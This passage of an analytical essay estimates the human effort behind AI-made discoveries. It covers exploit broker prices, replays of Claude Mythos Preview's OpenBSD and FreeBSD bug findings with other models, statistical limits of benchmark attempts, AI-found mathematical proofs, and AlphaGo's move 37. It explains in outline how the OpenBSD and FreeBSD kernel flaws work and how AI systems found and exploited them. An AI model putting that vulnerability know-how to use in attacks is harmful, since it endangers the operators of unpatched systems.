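With X at $500,000 and w at $150, a researcher could spend up to about 33 hours on a search without expecting to lose money if the chance of success were one in 100, about 330 hours if it were one in ten, and nearly 1,700 if it were one in two. The same price is therefore consistent with a search of less than a week or one of ten months. If we count everybody's failed searches as well, sensible sellers would spend at most about 3,300 hours per success, though they may need fewer.

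An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Kues had an attack that might have sold for half a million dollars, but he reported it to WordPress instead. If most people with the necessary skill would do the same, an offer can go unclaimed even when several of them could earn it. Sales to brokers also usually stay private, so someone may have sold such an attack on WordPress's core during the nearly ten years in which nobody published one.

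### What else is in the price

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, distinguish the cost of producing an attack from the price a buyer will pay for it. They say the price depends on the attack's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity and other operational demands, the legal risk, and the alternatives. Search effort affects the price mainly through scarcity, because few people will supply something that takes months to find.

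Demand can change an exploit's price without changing the effort needed to develop it. By common estimates, more than 500 million sites run WordPress. Finding the same flaws in a program with 5,000 users would have taken a researcher just as long, but probably no broker would have offered $500,000 for them. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker's 2024 price list offering $5–7 million for an attack on iPhones and up to $3 million for one on the Chrome browser. Attacks on iPhones may well take longer to develop, but we can't conclude from these prices that they take twice as long, because an iPhone is also a more valuable target to spy on.

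Exclusivity had an even clearer effect on the value of wp2shell. On July 16, its buyer would have had a little-known attack that worked on any site running the affected versions. Three days later, WordPress had fixed the flaws and sent out automatic updates, and anyone could download a working copy of the attack. Its value to a broker must have fallen to almost nothing, although the effort needed to find it had not changed.

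Brokers also pay for reliability, so an attack that works every time on a standard installation is worth much more than one that sometimes crashes the site or needs an unusual setting. The $500,000 is for a finished, reliable attack, and most of it may be payment for the escalation, the stage that Kues found hardest to follow. Using the price to measure how hard the first flaw was to notice would therefore be a mistake.

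Buyers also have alternatives to exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon survey in which 20% of break-ins began with a software flaw and 22% with stolen or misused passwords. A criminal who can buy passwords cheaply will not pay much for a new attack on the same company, however hard it was to find.

Bounties avoid some of these complications but add others. A software maker that pays for reports needs only enough evidence to fix the flaw, not secrecy or a reliable exploit, so it pays less than a broker for the same discovery. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. The increase could mean that each flaw took more work to find, that people reported more flaws, or that Google raised its rewards.

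Changes in price are better evidence than the prices themselves, provided that the product and the buyer stay the same. Prices for attacks on phones and browsers have multiplied as companies strengthened their products, and people in the trade told TechCrunch that the attacks had become more complex and took longer to develop. Rising demand may explain some of the increase. But if the price of a WordPress attack fell sharply after July 2026 while just as many sites used WordPress, the most likely reason would be that AI had made such attacks easier to find. The older price would then better indicate how scarce these attacks were when people had to find them without AI.

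Comparing the $25 that Kues spent with the $500,000 offer greatly exaggerates the change. It sets the running cost of one successful search against the market price of a finished product. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the cost of a finding should include all the false or failed attempts and the work of checking:

cost per confirmed finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of validating them) / (number of reports × share that are real)

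Kues spent the day after the search analyzing the attack and preparing his report. Eight hours at $150 an hour is $1,200, or 48 times the cost of the AI. If only one such search in 20 succeeded, the AI would cost $500 per success. Adding Kues's time brings the total to about $1,700, still a tiny fraction of the broker's price but nearly 70 times the $25 in the headline.

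## What does it show when another model finds the same bug?

The successful run was also only a small part of the cost of finding a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings besides this bug, which was the most serious. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

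The bug is in networking code from 1998. When data is lost between two computers, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the gaps. OpenBSD checked where a reported range ended but not where it started, which is usually harmless. It also compared positions by subtracting them, and when two positions are extremely far apart the result wraps around, so one can count as both before and after the other. OpenBSD could then delete the last gap on its list and try to attach a new gap to it, which crashes the machine. To find the bug, a reader has to notice both mistakes and see that together they allow a case that looks impossible.

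Other people soon tried to repeat the discovery with cheaper models. Such tests are much easier to arrange than a blind replay with people, but the results depend heavily on how much of the answer each model receives.

### What to count as the cost of a search

The $20,000 OpenBSD search cost about $500 per finding if there were 40 findings and any of them would do, but the full $20,000 if the searcher wanted only a flaw as serious as this one. The $50 figure is roughly the cost of examining the right file, so its human equivalent is the time a person would need after being given that file. None of these figures include the wages of the people who built the system or of the contractors who check Anthropic's reports before developers see them.

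To measure how reliably a model finds a bug, someone has to repeat the search under the same conditions and count the successes. Anthropic's thousand runs don't provide such a rate, because its system gives each run a different file, and perhaps only one run started from the file with the bug. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because even a model that notices the bug only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first try.

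The success rate can greatly change the cost. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, each costs $20 to examine, and the model works through them in random order. If it always detects the bug when it reaches the right file, the search costs about $10,000 on average. If it detects the bug only one time in five, the search takes five passes on average and costs about $90,000. Starting with the most suspicious files would reduce both figures.

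### What the other models received

The best-known replay came from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based bug finding. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the faulty OpenBSD function and the function containing CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system. The models received background information, such as that a certain length came straight from the network, and in some tests a hint to consider numbers that wrap around. For the OpenBSD bug, that hint reveals a large part of the answer.

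All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD bug. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, widely quoted AISLE's results. Fort himself calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested whether models could recognise the repaired FreeBSD function as safe. The models had found the flaw in every run on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired version. A model was therefore only about one and a half times as likely to report a flaw when it was present as when it was absent. If a model raised false alarms at that rate on 41 other pieces of code, it would report about 28 false flaws alongside the real one. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since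 a repaired function still looks a lot like a faulty one.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compared two hint levels in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models either the faulty function or the whole file containing it, and let each try eight times. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model received a whole file and planned how to divide it into pieces, then a separate agent examined each piece. Fort also tested whole files in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, but first had a cheap model write notes on where outside data enters the code.

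| Replay | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Function, background and some hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | Function | 3 of 5 models on every attempt | At most 4 of 40 attempts in full |
| Semgrep | Whole file | 2 of 40 attempts, in part | 1 of 40 attempts, in part |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, examined in pieces | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6 attempts |
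| Fort, follow-up | Whole file and model-written notes | 13 of 18 attempts | Not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's. Dividing the file probably explains much of the difference. Vidoc's workflow split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, so one agent was told to focus on the faulty function even though no person had picked it out. Tests on a single function can therefore show what a full search might find, if someone also pays to examine the other pieces and sorts out the false alarms. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, but at close to that price, searching 1,000 files would cost more than Anthropic's whole OpenBSD search.

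In other searches, sorting the reports was a large part of the work. Fort ran a very cheap model over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and still had hundreds of candidates after automatic filtering. Reviewers examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, including one about 26 years old. AISLE spent under $100 on all its model use that weekend, not counting the reviewers' time. In an independent test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran the same software on about 50 files with two freely downloadable models. One model found the FreeBSD flaw on a second run, but the flaw was hard to pick out among the false alarms.

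Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, repeated the discovery with an automated workflow. He describes the work on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code, and Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a test machine. He says one investigation costs $30 to $150, depending on the model. Because he already knew about the bug when he chose the target, this is weaker evidence than his later results, in which an improved version of the workflow found unreported flaws in other projects.

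It is still unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding bugs for the same money. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded after the model's release. The May total was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on bug searches had also risen sharply.

### Six bugs, three attempts each

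*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, May 2026), the most careful replay, tested three models on six bugs connected with Mythos Preview, giving each model three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in none.

The models received the faulty file, a list of its functions and a list of common kinds of mistake. The list of mistakes included treating a reserved value as an ordinary one, the mistake behind the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. The prompts left out the CVE numbers, the fixes and any description of the bugs. A model could search for at most 15 minutes and report only one flaw per file, which a second stage then checked. The FreeBSD flaw appears in two related files, so each attempt at it could produce two reports.

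GPT-5.5 and Opus had six successes between them. Four were on the FreeBSD flaw, and the other two, both by GPT-5.5, were on a bug in FFmpeg's handling of broadcast video. No model found the OpenBSD bug or the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. They mostly settled on other suspicious code in the same file. Kimi K2 submitted the most reports, 21, and none was right.

An attempt that reported a different real bug also counted as a failure. GPT-5.5 once found one of the six bugs while working on another. The scores therefore measure how often a model reports one particular bug first, a stricter test than whether it can find serious bugs at all. A human reviewer allowed only one report would face the same problem.

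Three attempts are too few to distinguish a bug that a model never finds from one that it finds occasionally. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all three 86% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. David and Gervais acknowledge this limit. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, which came from a different model and a much larger search.

The totals are imprecise too. If all 18 attempts were independent, 5 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 54%, and 1 success with a rate from almost zero to 27%. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The score for Opus 4.7 may also come from an older model, because the methods section gives the model's technical name as claude-opus-4-20250514, which contains a date in May 2025.

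Repeating the same task also adds less information than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. For 83% of the pairs of system and task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the system, how long the task takes people, and independent chance in each run, the figure would have been about 60%. So we learn a lot about the FreeBSD flaw from three successes on it, but little about other flaws. Testing 18 different bugs once each would have given a better estimate of a model's general ability than testing six bugs three times each.

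### Are the same bugs hard for people and models?

None of these replays included people, so we can learn about human effort from them only if we know how closely difficulty for a model follows difficulty for a person.

For METR's tasks, how hard a task is for AI is fairly closely related to how long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, and found that human time is a good predictor of that difficulty overall. By their standard, a good predictor accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty, which leaves many exceptions. Suppose two thirds of tasks take people between one eighth and eight times as long as a typical task. If human time accounts for half of the variation, then an estimate of human time based on exact knowledge of a task's difficulty for AI would still be off by a factor of more than about four for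 a third of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the relationship between AI difficulty and human time almost disappears for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. AI systems find the half-hour tasks hardly more difficult than the two-minute ones, so we can't infer from their success how long a task in this range would take a person. This is a problem for the BRIDGE method, which converts difficulty into human time with a straight line. They also warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen for tasks longer than METR's, which would include a search said to take months.

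Human time predicts AI success less well in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships for video understanding and for a broad range of workplace tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. At publication, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Some tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents, which forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through and failed to check their work. By contrast, Mythos Preview had reliably solved AISI's much longer security tasks.

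Models and people can also differ on which security problems are harder. Fort gave models a short piece of Java code that looks dangerous but discards the user's input before it can do harm. He says a junior analyst should get this right. GPT-OSS-120b, which had fully explained the OpenBSD bug, got it wrong, and so did many larger models. Anyone who inferred human difficulty from that model's results would conclude that the Java exercise was harder for people than the OpenBSD bug. Some newer models have since passed the Java test, so a ranking based on models can change even when the difficulty for people has not.

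Replays are more useful for estimating human effort when we can see why the models succeeded. The FreeBSD function copies credentials from a network message into a 128-byte space without checking that they fit. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades and security reviewers are trained to look for it, so a competent reviewer who was shown the function would probably find the flaw quickly. Models given the same hint found it too, which is consistent with this. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a forum author with some security experience was more surprised that people had missed these bugs than that models had found them. Lack of attention seems the most likely reason people missed the FreeBSD flaw. Difficulty probably also played a part with the OpenBSD bug, since most models missed it even when they had the right function.

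### The FreeBSD flaw and its 2007 relative

There is also direct evidence that a person could find the FreeBSD flaw. Flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a hostile commentary, traces the faulty code to the University of Michigan in 2000. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a descendant of that code and repaired it in 2007. FreeBSD imported the same code in 2008 without the repair. An analysis by Rival Security, which Giacomo excerpted on a mailing list, identifies the earlier flaw as CVE-2007-3999 and describes MIT's repair as nearly identical to the one FreeBSD made in 2026.

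If this history is right, somebody found the essential mistake 19 years before Mythos Preview did. The history also exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Carlini and colleagues tested their model on unknown bugs because a model can't have memorised a bug that nobody has reported. But it may have learned about a closely related bug and its fix.

The shared history doesn't prove the commentary's stronger claim that the discovery was mere retrieval. The 2007 repair was public and may well have been in the training data, but we don't know whether the model used it. A missing length check is also so common that a model could recognise one without having seen this example.

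Fort's scanner found an unreported 26-year-old bug in FreeBSD that allows a rough comparison. Given the right file, six small or mid-priced models found it in 17 of 19 attempts, compared with 13 of 18 for CVE-2026-4747. So models can apparently find an old memory error just as often when no public report of it exists. But Fort's scanner had already found this bug with one of the six models, so it was bound to be fairly easy for models of that kind. A better test would take several missing length checks that people had found and compare how often models find those with a published related bug and those without.

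Anthropic's main claim about this flaw concerned the exploit. According to flyingpenguin, Carlini said by email that Mythos Preview used one system he had built to find the flaw and another to write the exploit. The 2007 repair would have helped much less with the exploit than with finding the flaw. But three days after FreeBSD published its repair, Calif used the older Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits in about four hours. Calif started from the published flaw, so its result doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find.

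The effort a person would have needed to find the flaw depends on whether they knew about the 2007 repair. If they did, they could have listed the other programs that used the Michigan code and checked each for the same fix, which might have taken a few hours per program. Without that knowledge, they would have had to choose one file of about 1,650 lines from a kernel of 7.5 million lines and then notice the missing check. A model trained on public code and vulnerability reports may be closer to the person who knew about the repair, so a fair comparison would give a human searcher access to the same reports and time to search them.

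## How is difficulty judged for findings in mathematics, science and games?

People know the question in an open mathematical problem long before anyone knows the answer, whereas nobody could have set out to find the FreeBSD flaw in particular, because nobody knew it was there. Failed attempts at an open problem also leave traces, such as proofs of special cases and surveys of what has been tried. From these an estimator can learn something about how much attention the problem had, which is mostly guesswork for a vulnerability. But mathematicians seldom publish the months of work that led nowhere, and their papers don't include the hours spent.

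### A famous problem with a short proof

A graph is a set of points joined by lines. The cycle double cover conjecture is that in any graph where no single line is the only link between two parts, we can choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice. A cube is an easy example, since the outlines of its six faces cover each edge twice.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour, using 64 agents in parallel. The problem is at least 80 years old, based on a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte that Zhang (2026) cites in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, though many reports gave its age as 50. People had certainly worked on it, since *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), a guide to the proof, lists surveys and books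 on the conjecture by three mathematicians.

Yet the proof is short and starts from an old theorem. François Jaeger showed in the 1970s that we can label every line in such a graph with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels meeting at any point add up to zero (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Geelen (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* that the new proof uses linear algebra to turn those labels into pairs of colours, with each colour appearing an even number of times at every point. The lines of any one colour then split into loops. Since every line has two colours, the loops cover each line twice.

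Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, thinks people could have found this solution in the 1980s. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. He imagines a mathematician trying the natural labelling, seeing the algebra fail, and concluding that the problem couldn't be that easy. The model, however, kept trying small variations. If he is right, people searched less thoroughly than the hours they spent on the conjecture suggest, because many of them may have tried the same labelling and then stopped.

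Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a different reason in Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Once a problem is known to be hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so a famous problem may get little attention for decades. OpenAI's prompt countered both effects by instructing the model to assume that a complete proof existed, an assurance no graph theorist had, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

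Bloom had read the proof before he said it could have been found in the 1980s, so his judgment is open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. He himself writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and revised their view after somebody found a surprisingly simple proof. But a proof can be simple to read and still hard to find, just as a four-line repair can fix a deep bug. The old theorem and the 1983 paper show that people had what they needed for the proof, but not that a typical graph theorist would have put it together in weeks rather than years.

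### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with Claude in about six weeks.

This problem has an unusually good human comparison. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a more general version since the first year of his doctorate, nearly 12 years earlier, and expected to need another year. After Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 has a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, and that readers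 using AI models found problems in the argument within about eight hours.

Masullo's time is censored, so we know only that one very committed specialist needed more than 12 years for his particular approach. He also aimed at a wider family of functions than the original hypothesis covers. We know about him because he got far enough to have a draft, so the comparison leaves out people who gave up on the hypothesis after two or three years.

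Published forecasts of when a problem will be solved don't measure how hard it would be for people alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. His guess depended on how fast AI would improve as well as on how hard the problem was. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the hours that people without AI would have needed.

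Alpöge also shares credit for the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge as saying that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and chose the situation in which to extend them, and that Claude then went far beyond him. The human reference searcher could start from nothing or with Alpöge's two ideas, which would make the search much shorter.

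The length of the proof is poor evidence of difficulty. It is 17 million lines long, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean proofs can be far longer than ordinary ones. For example, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess by Paul Erdős about points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written argument took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. At that ratio, 17 million lines would be about 255 pages. The ratio could be very different here, because much of the 1.2 million lines derived one deep result that the standard library lacked.

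The ideas in a proof are better evidence of difficulty than its length. In October OpenAI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof used many things people had toyed with but not put together, whereas the November proof of the full hypothesis seems, at first glance, completely different. Specialists are still working through that proof, but if his impression holds up, people lacked some of the ideas it needed as well as a way to combine them. That would make the full hypothesis hard in a way the cycle double cover conjecture was not.

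### Was the problem hard, or had nobody tried?

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. Some became central to whole fields, while others attracted almost nobody. Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, and by 2026 it listed more than 1,200. AI companies and hobbyists have used the list as a test since late 2025.

"Open" on this list originally meant little more than that someone had searched for a published solution and found none. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that an AI model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also describes a Google DeepMind project that went through 700 problems marked as open. The project found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine,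 so we know that people could solve those nine.

Tao has warned against judging the difficulty of the remaining problems by their age. According to The Decoder, he argues that if a problem was open for 50 years before an AI solved it, the most likely explanation is that nobody had really tried. He also noticed that the more of the work AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be. This is partly a selection effect, because it costs little to run an automated system on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward answers.

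Neglect doesn't explain every case. Problem 1196 asks about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had thought about it for seven years and consulted several experts. Nature reports that people who tried the problem began by rephrasing it in the language of probability, while GPT solved it in its original terms. Skilled people had tried the problem but started the same way, so the survival model would overestimate its difficulty for somebody who started differently.

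To separate studied problems from neglected ones, the research group Epoch AI asked Bloom in August 2026 to choose the unsolved Erdős problems he thought both significant and difficult. He chose 68. In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem and $300 to spend. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. By October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI.

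Bloom's list is useful because he made it before anyone had the answers, so hindsight could not affect his choices. If specialists now find that most of the 17 solutions are short combinations of known methods, that will show that expert judgments of difficulty are unreliable even for well-studied problems. But this finding would need the same caution as Bloom's remark about the 1980s, because the specialists will have read the solutions.

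A better test would compare solved problems with unsolved ones. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had given its agents, or roughly 9%. Suppose mathematicians had made serious attempts on 30% of the solved problems and 60% of the rest. Neglect would then explain much of what AI had solved. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company has not said which problems its agents failed to solve, so we can't make this comparison.

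### Time estimates made before the solution

Some open problems also come with an estimate of how long a human would need to solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems contributed by mathematicians. For each problem, the contributors had to guess how long the person most capable of solving it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt, from 2–4 for some problems to 50–100 for others.

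This question is well posed because it specifies who is searching, their working hours and their chance of success, but contributors generally stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks the wide range of guesses still carries some information. That seems reasonable, because a mathematician who can't tell whether a problem would take two months or six can probably tell whether it would take two months or ten years.

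Barreto and Liam Price, who also works on Erdős problems, used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of the problems in the set. The task was to find large hypergraphs, collections of overlapping groups of points, that avoid a certain pattern. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He also estimated that about ten people knew the problem well and that five to ten had seriously tried it.

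These two estimates can be checked against each other. If an expert has an even chance of solving the problem within two months, and the chance of success stays the same from week to week, then seven experts who each worked on it for a full month would all fail only about 9% of the time. If each worked for two weeks, all seven would fail about 30% of the time. So either the serious attempts were fairly short, or most of those who tried were slower than the expert Brian had in mind, or his estimate of one to three months was too low. Asking the five to ten people how long they spent would take little effort and would help show which explanation is right.

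Brian had wondered about the approach that worked, but it had seemed hard to carry out, so most of the remaining human effort would have gone into executing the idea rather than finding it. In Epoch AI's later tests, three recent models solved the problem in 5 of 12 attempts, while three others, chosen to find out which model could first have solved it, failed in all 12. The time a person would have needed was the same regardless of which model was tested.

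Direct comparisons with a known person are rarer. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers said GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had already spent considerable time. If people in his position recorded how long they had worked on a problem before asking a model, the field would soon have a useful collection of censored human times for real research problems.

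### How long would the result have waited for someone else?

Historians of science have long asked whether a discovery would have been made without the person who made it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that discoveries and inventions become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and society wants them. In 1961 Robert Merton went further. He thought it was normal for a discovery to have several finders, and that many discoveries with one finder looked unique only because others working on the same problem stopped when they saw the result in print.

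Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce numbers like theirs. He imagined 1,000 people in blindfolds, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The number of hands that land on an apple then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one:

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

| Number of finders | Price's model, per 1,000 discoveries | Merton's cases |
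|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Left out |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

In this model, about 42% of the discoveries that are made have more than one finder, so multiple discovery is common, though not the norm that Merton took it to be. Nobody makes 37% of the available discoveries, so those were hardly inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this argument in the late 1970s, pointing out that if the pattern is consistent with chance, it can be explained without assuming that the times were especially ripe.

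The model fits the last row badly, predicting four discoveries with five or more finders where Merton recorded 17. This is probably because discoveries differ, and some are so easy or so popular that many people reach them. We therefore can't apply the average of one finder to a particular result.

The time between independent discoveries of the same thing is a more direct measure of difficulty. In about a fifth of Merton's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart. If every discovery had the same yearly chance of being found again, a fifth within one year would imply an average wait of four and a half years, and only about 11% of the gaps would exceed ten years. So the expected wait also varies a great deal from one discovery to another. The recorded gaps are biased towards short ones, because publishing a result usually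 ends the search for it and because a list of multiple discoveries leaves out anything found only once.

In the 1960s, the economist Jacob Schmookler raised a more basic objection, arguing that many supposed multiples are different inventions that share a name. Several people built steamboats, for example, but the boats were not the same. His objection matters less in mathematics, where two proofs of one theorem settle the same question, and for vulnerabilities, where two reports can point to the same faulty line. Merton's claim about single discoveries is also hard to test, because whenever there was no second finder, he could say that someone had stopped before making the discovery.

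Masullo is an example of the kind of person Merton had in mind. If Alpöge had published a year later, there might have been a second proof, provided the gaps in the draft can be closed. There was no known rival for the cycle double cover conjecture, and the decades without a proof suggest that people without AI might have left it open for many more years. The proof is short, so a person who tried the right labelling might have finished in days, but perhaps nobody would have tried it.

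### Ten years against two days

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system of several Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. Its best-known success came from a question set by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. The press widely reported that the system solved in two days a problem that had taken his team ten years.

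Penadés studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus shells. Some of these pieces carry the genes for a shell but not for the tail it needs to get its DNA into another cell. His team wanted to know how the same pieces ended up in many species of bacteria. The team had found, but not yet published, that the shells can attach to tails from viruses that infect different species, which lets the DNA enter those species. Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem. It returned five hypotheses, and the one ranked highest matched his team's result.

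The ten years and the two days cover different work. The ten years include discovering these pieces of DNA, growing bacteria and running the experiments that showed the answer was right. The co-scientist did none of that. It started from a question the team had already made precise, which may have taken years, and produced a hypothesis that somebody would still have had to test. The human equivalent of its two days is the time a microbiologist would need to write down the same idea after reading the same page and the relevant papers.

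That time might have been quite short, because a good part of the answer was already in print. The title of a 2023 paper by Penadés's group stated that these pieces of DNA steal the tails of viruses to spread. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had received that paper, and quoted Penadés as saying that everything had been published, "but in different bits." The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from outside the cell, including from viruses of other species.

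However, his own group had written that paper and did not see the answer at first. According to *New Scientist*, they had assumed that a shell could use only tails made in the same cell. The system may have succeeded because it worked without that assumption. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years of work. The missing step may therefore have been small and still have held up the best-informed people in the field, much as the expert on web compression missed the HTTP/2 attack.

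Before the result was published, it would have been easy to test how hard the step was for others. Twenty microbiologists who work on similar viruses could have been given the same page, the 2023 paper, and a day each to list five hypotheses in order. If eight had included the right one, that would have shown that the idea was within an ordinary specialist's reach and that the ten years were spent mostly on other things. If none had, the comparison would be more impressive. At eight hours per person, the test would have taken 160 hours in total, far less than it takes to repeat a search for a software flaw.

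### Move 37

In games, researchers can use a model of human play instead of imagining how a human would search. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game, which it went on to win, surprised professional commentators. DeepMind's David Silver said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

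The estimate came from a neural network in AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves from about 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an internet server. The network gives a probability to every legal move in a position. In tests on positions outside its training data, the move it rated most likely was the one the person had played 57% of the time. This is good for Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves.

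But an average accuracy of 57% is little evidence that the network's very low probabilities are accurate. To check a figure of one in 10,000, someone would have to collect many moves that received about that probability and count how often people played them. The figure also describes amateurs playing ordinary games, and a top professional with an hour to study the position might have a much better chance of finding the move.

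Three days later, Lee turned the fourth game in his favour with his 78th move, which had also received odds of around one in 10,000. A human can therefore play a move that looks almost impossible for a human by this measure.

Very unlikely moves also turn up regularly in human games. Suppose each position has 100 legal moves to which the network gives a probability of one in 10,000 each. The chance that a person plays one of them is 1%, so a game of 200 moves would contain about two. Nearly all will be blunders. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good, but the human model measures only how unlikely a move is.

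For code review, the equivalent network would predict whether a reviewer will next open another file, trace a value, write a test or move on, given what they have read so far. Training it would require detailed recordings of reviewers at work, including the many sessions in which they found nothing. Estimators could then run the simulated reviewer thousands of times on the unrepaired version of a program and measure how often and how soon it found the flaw. The odds of a single step would mean something different from the odds of a move in Go, because a Go player gets only one chance at a position and a reviewer gets many chances to find a flaw. A reviewer who makes 100 small decisions an hour, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to the flaw, would find it in about 100 hours on average.

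### Maia and the level of the player

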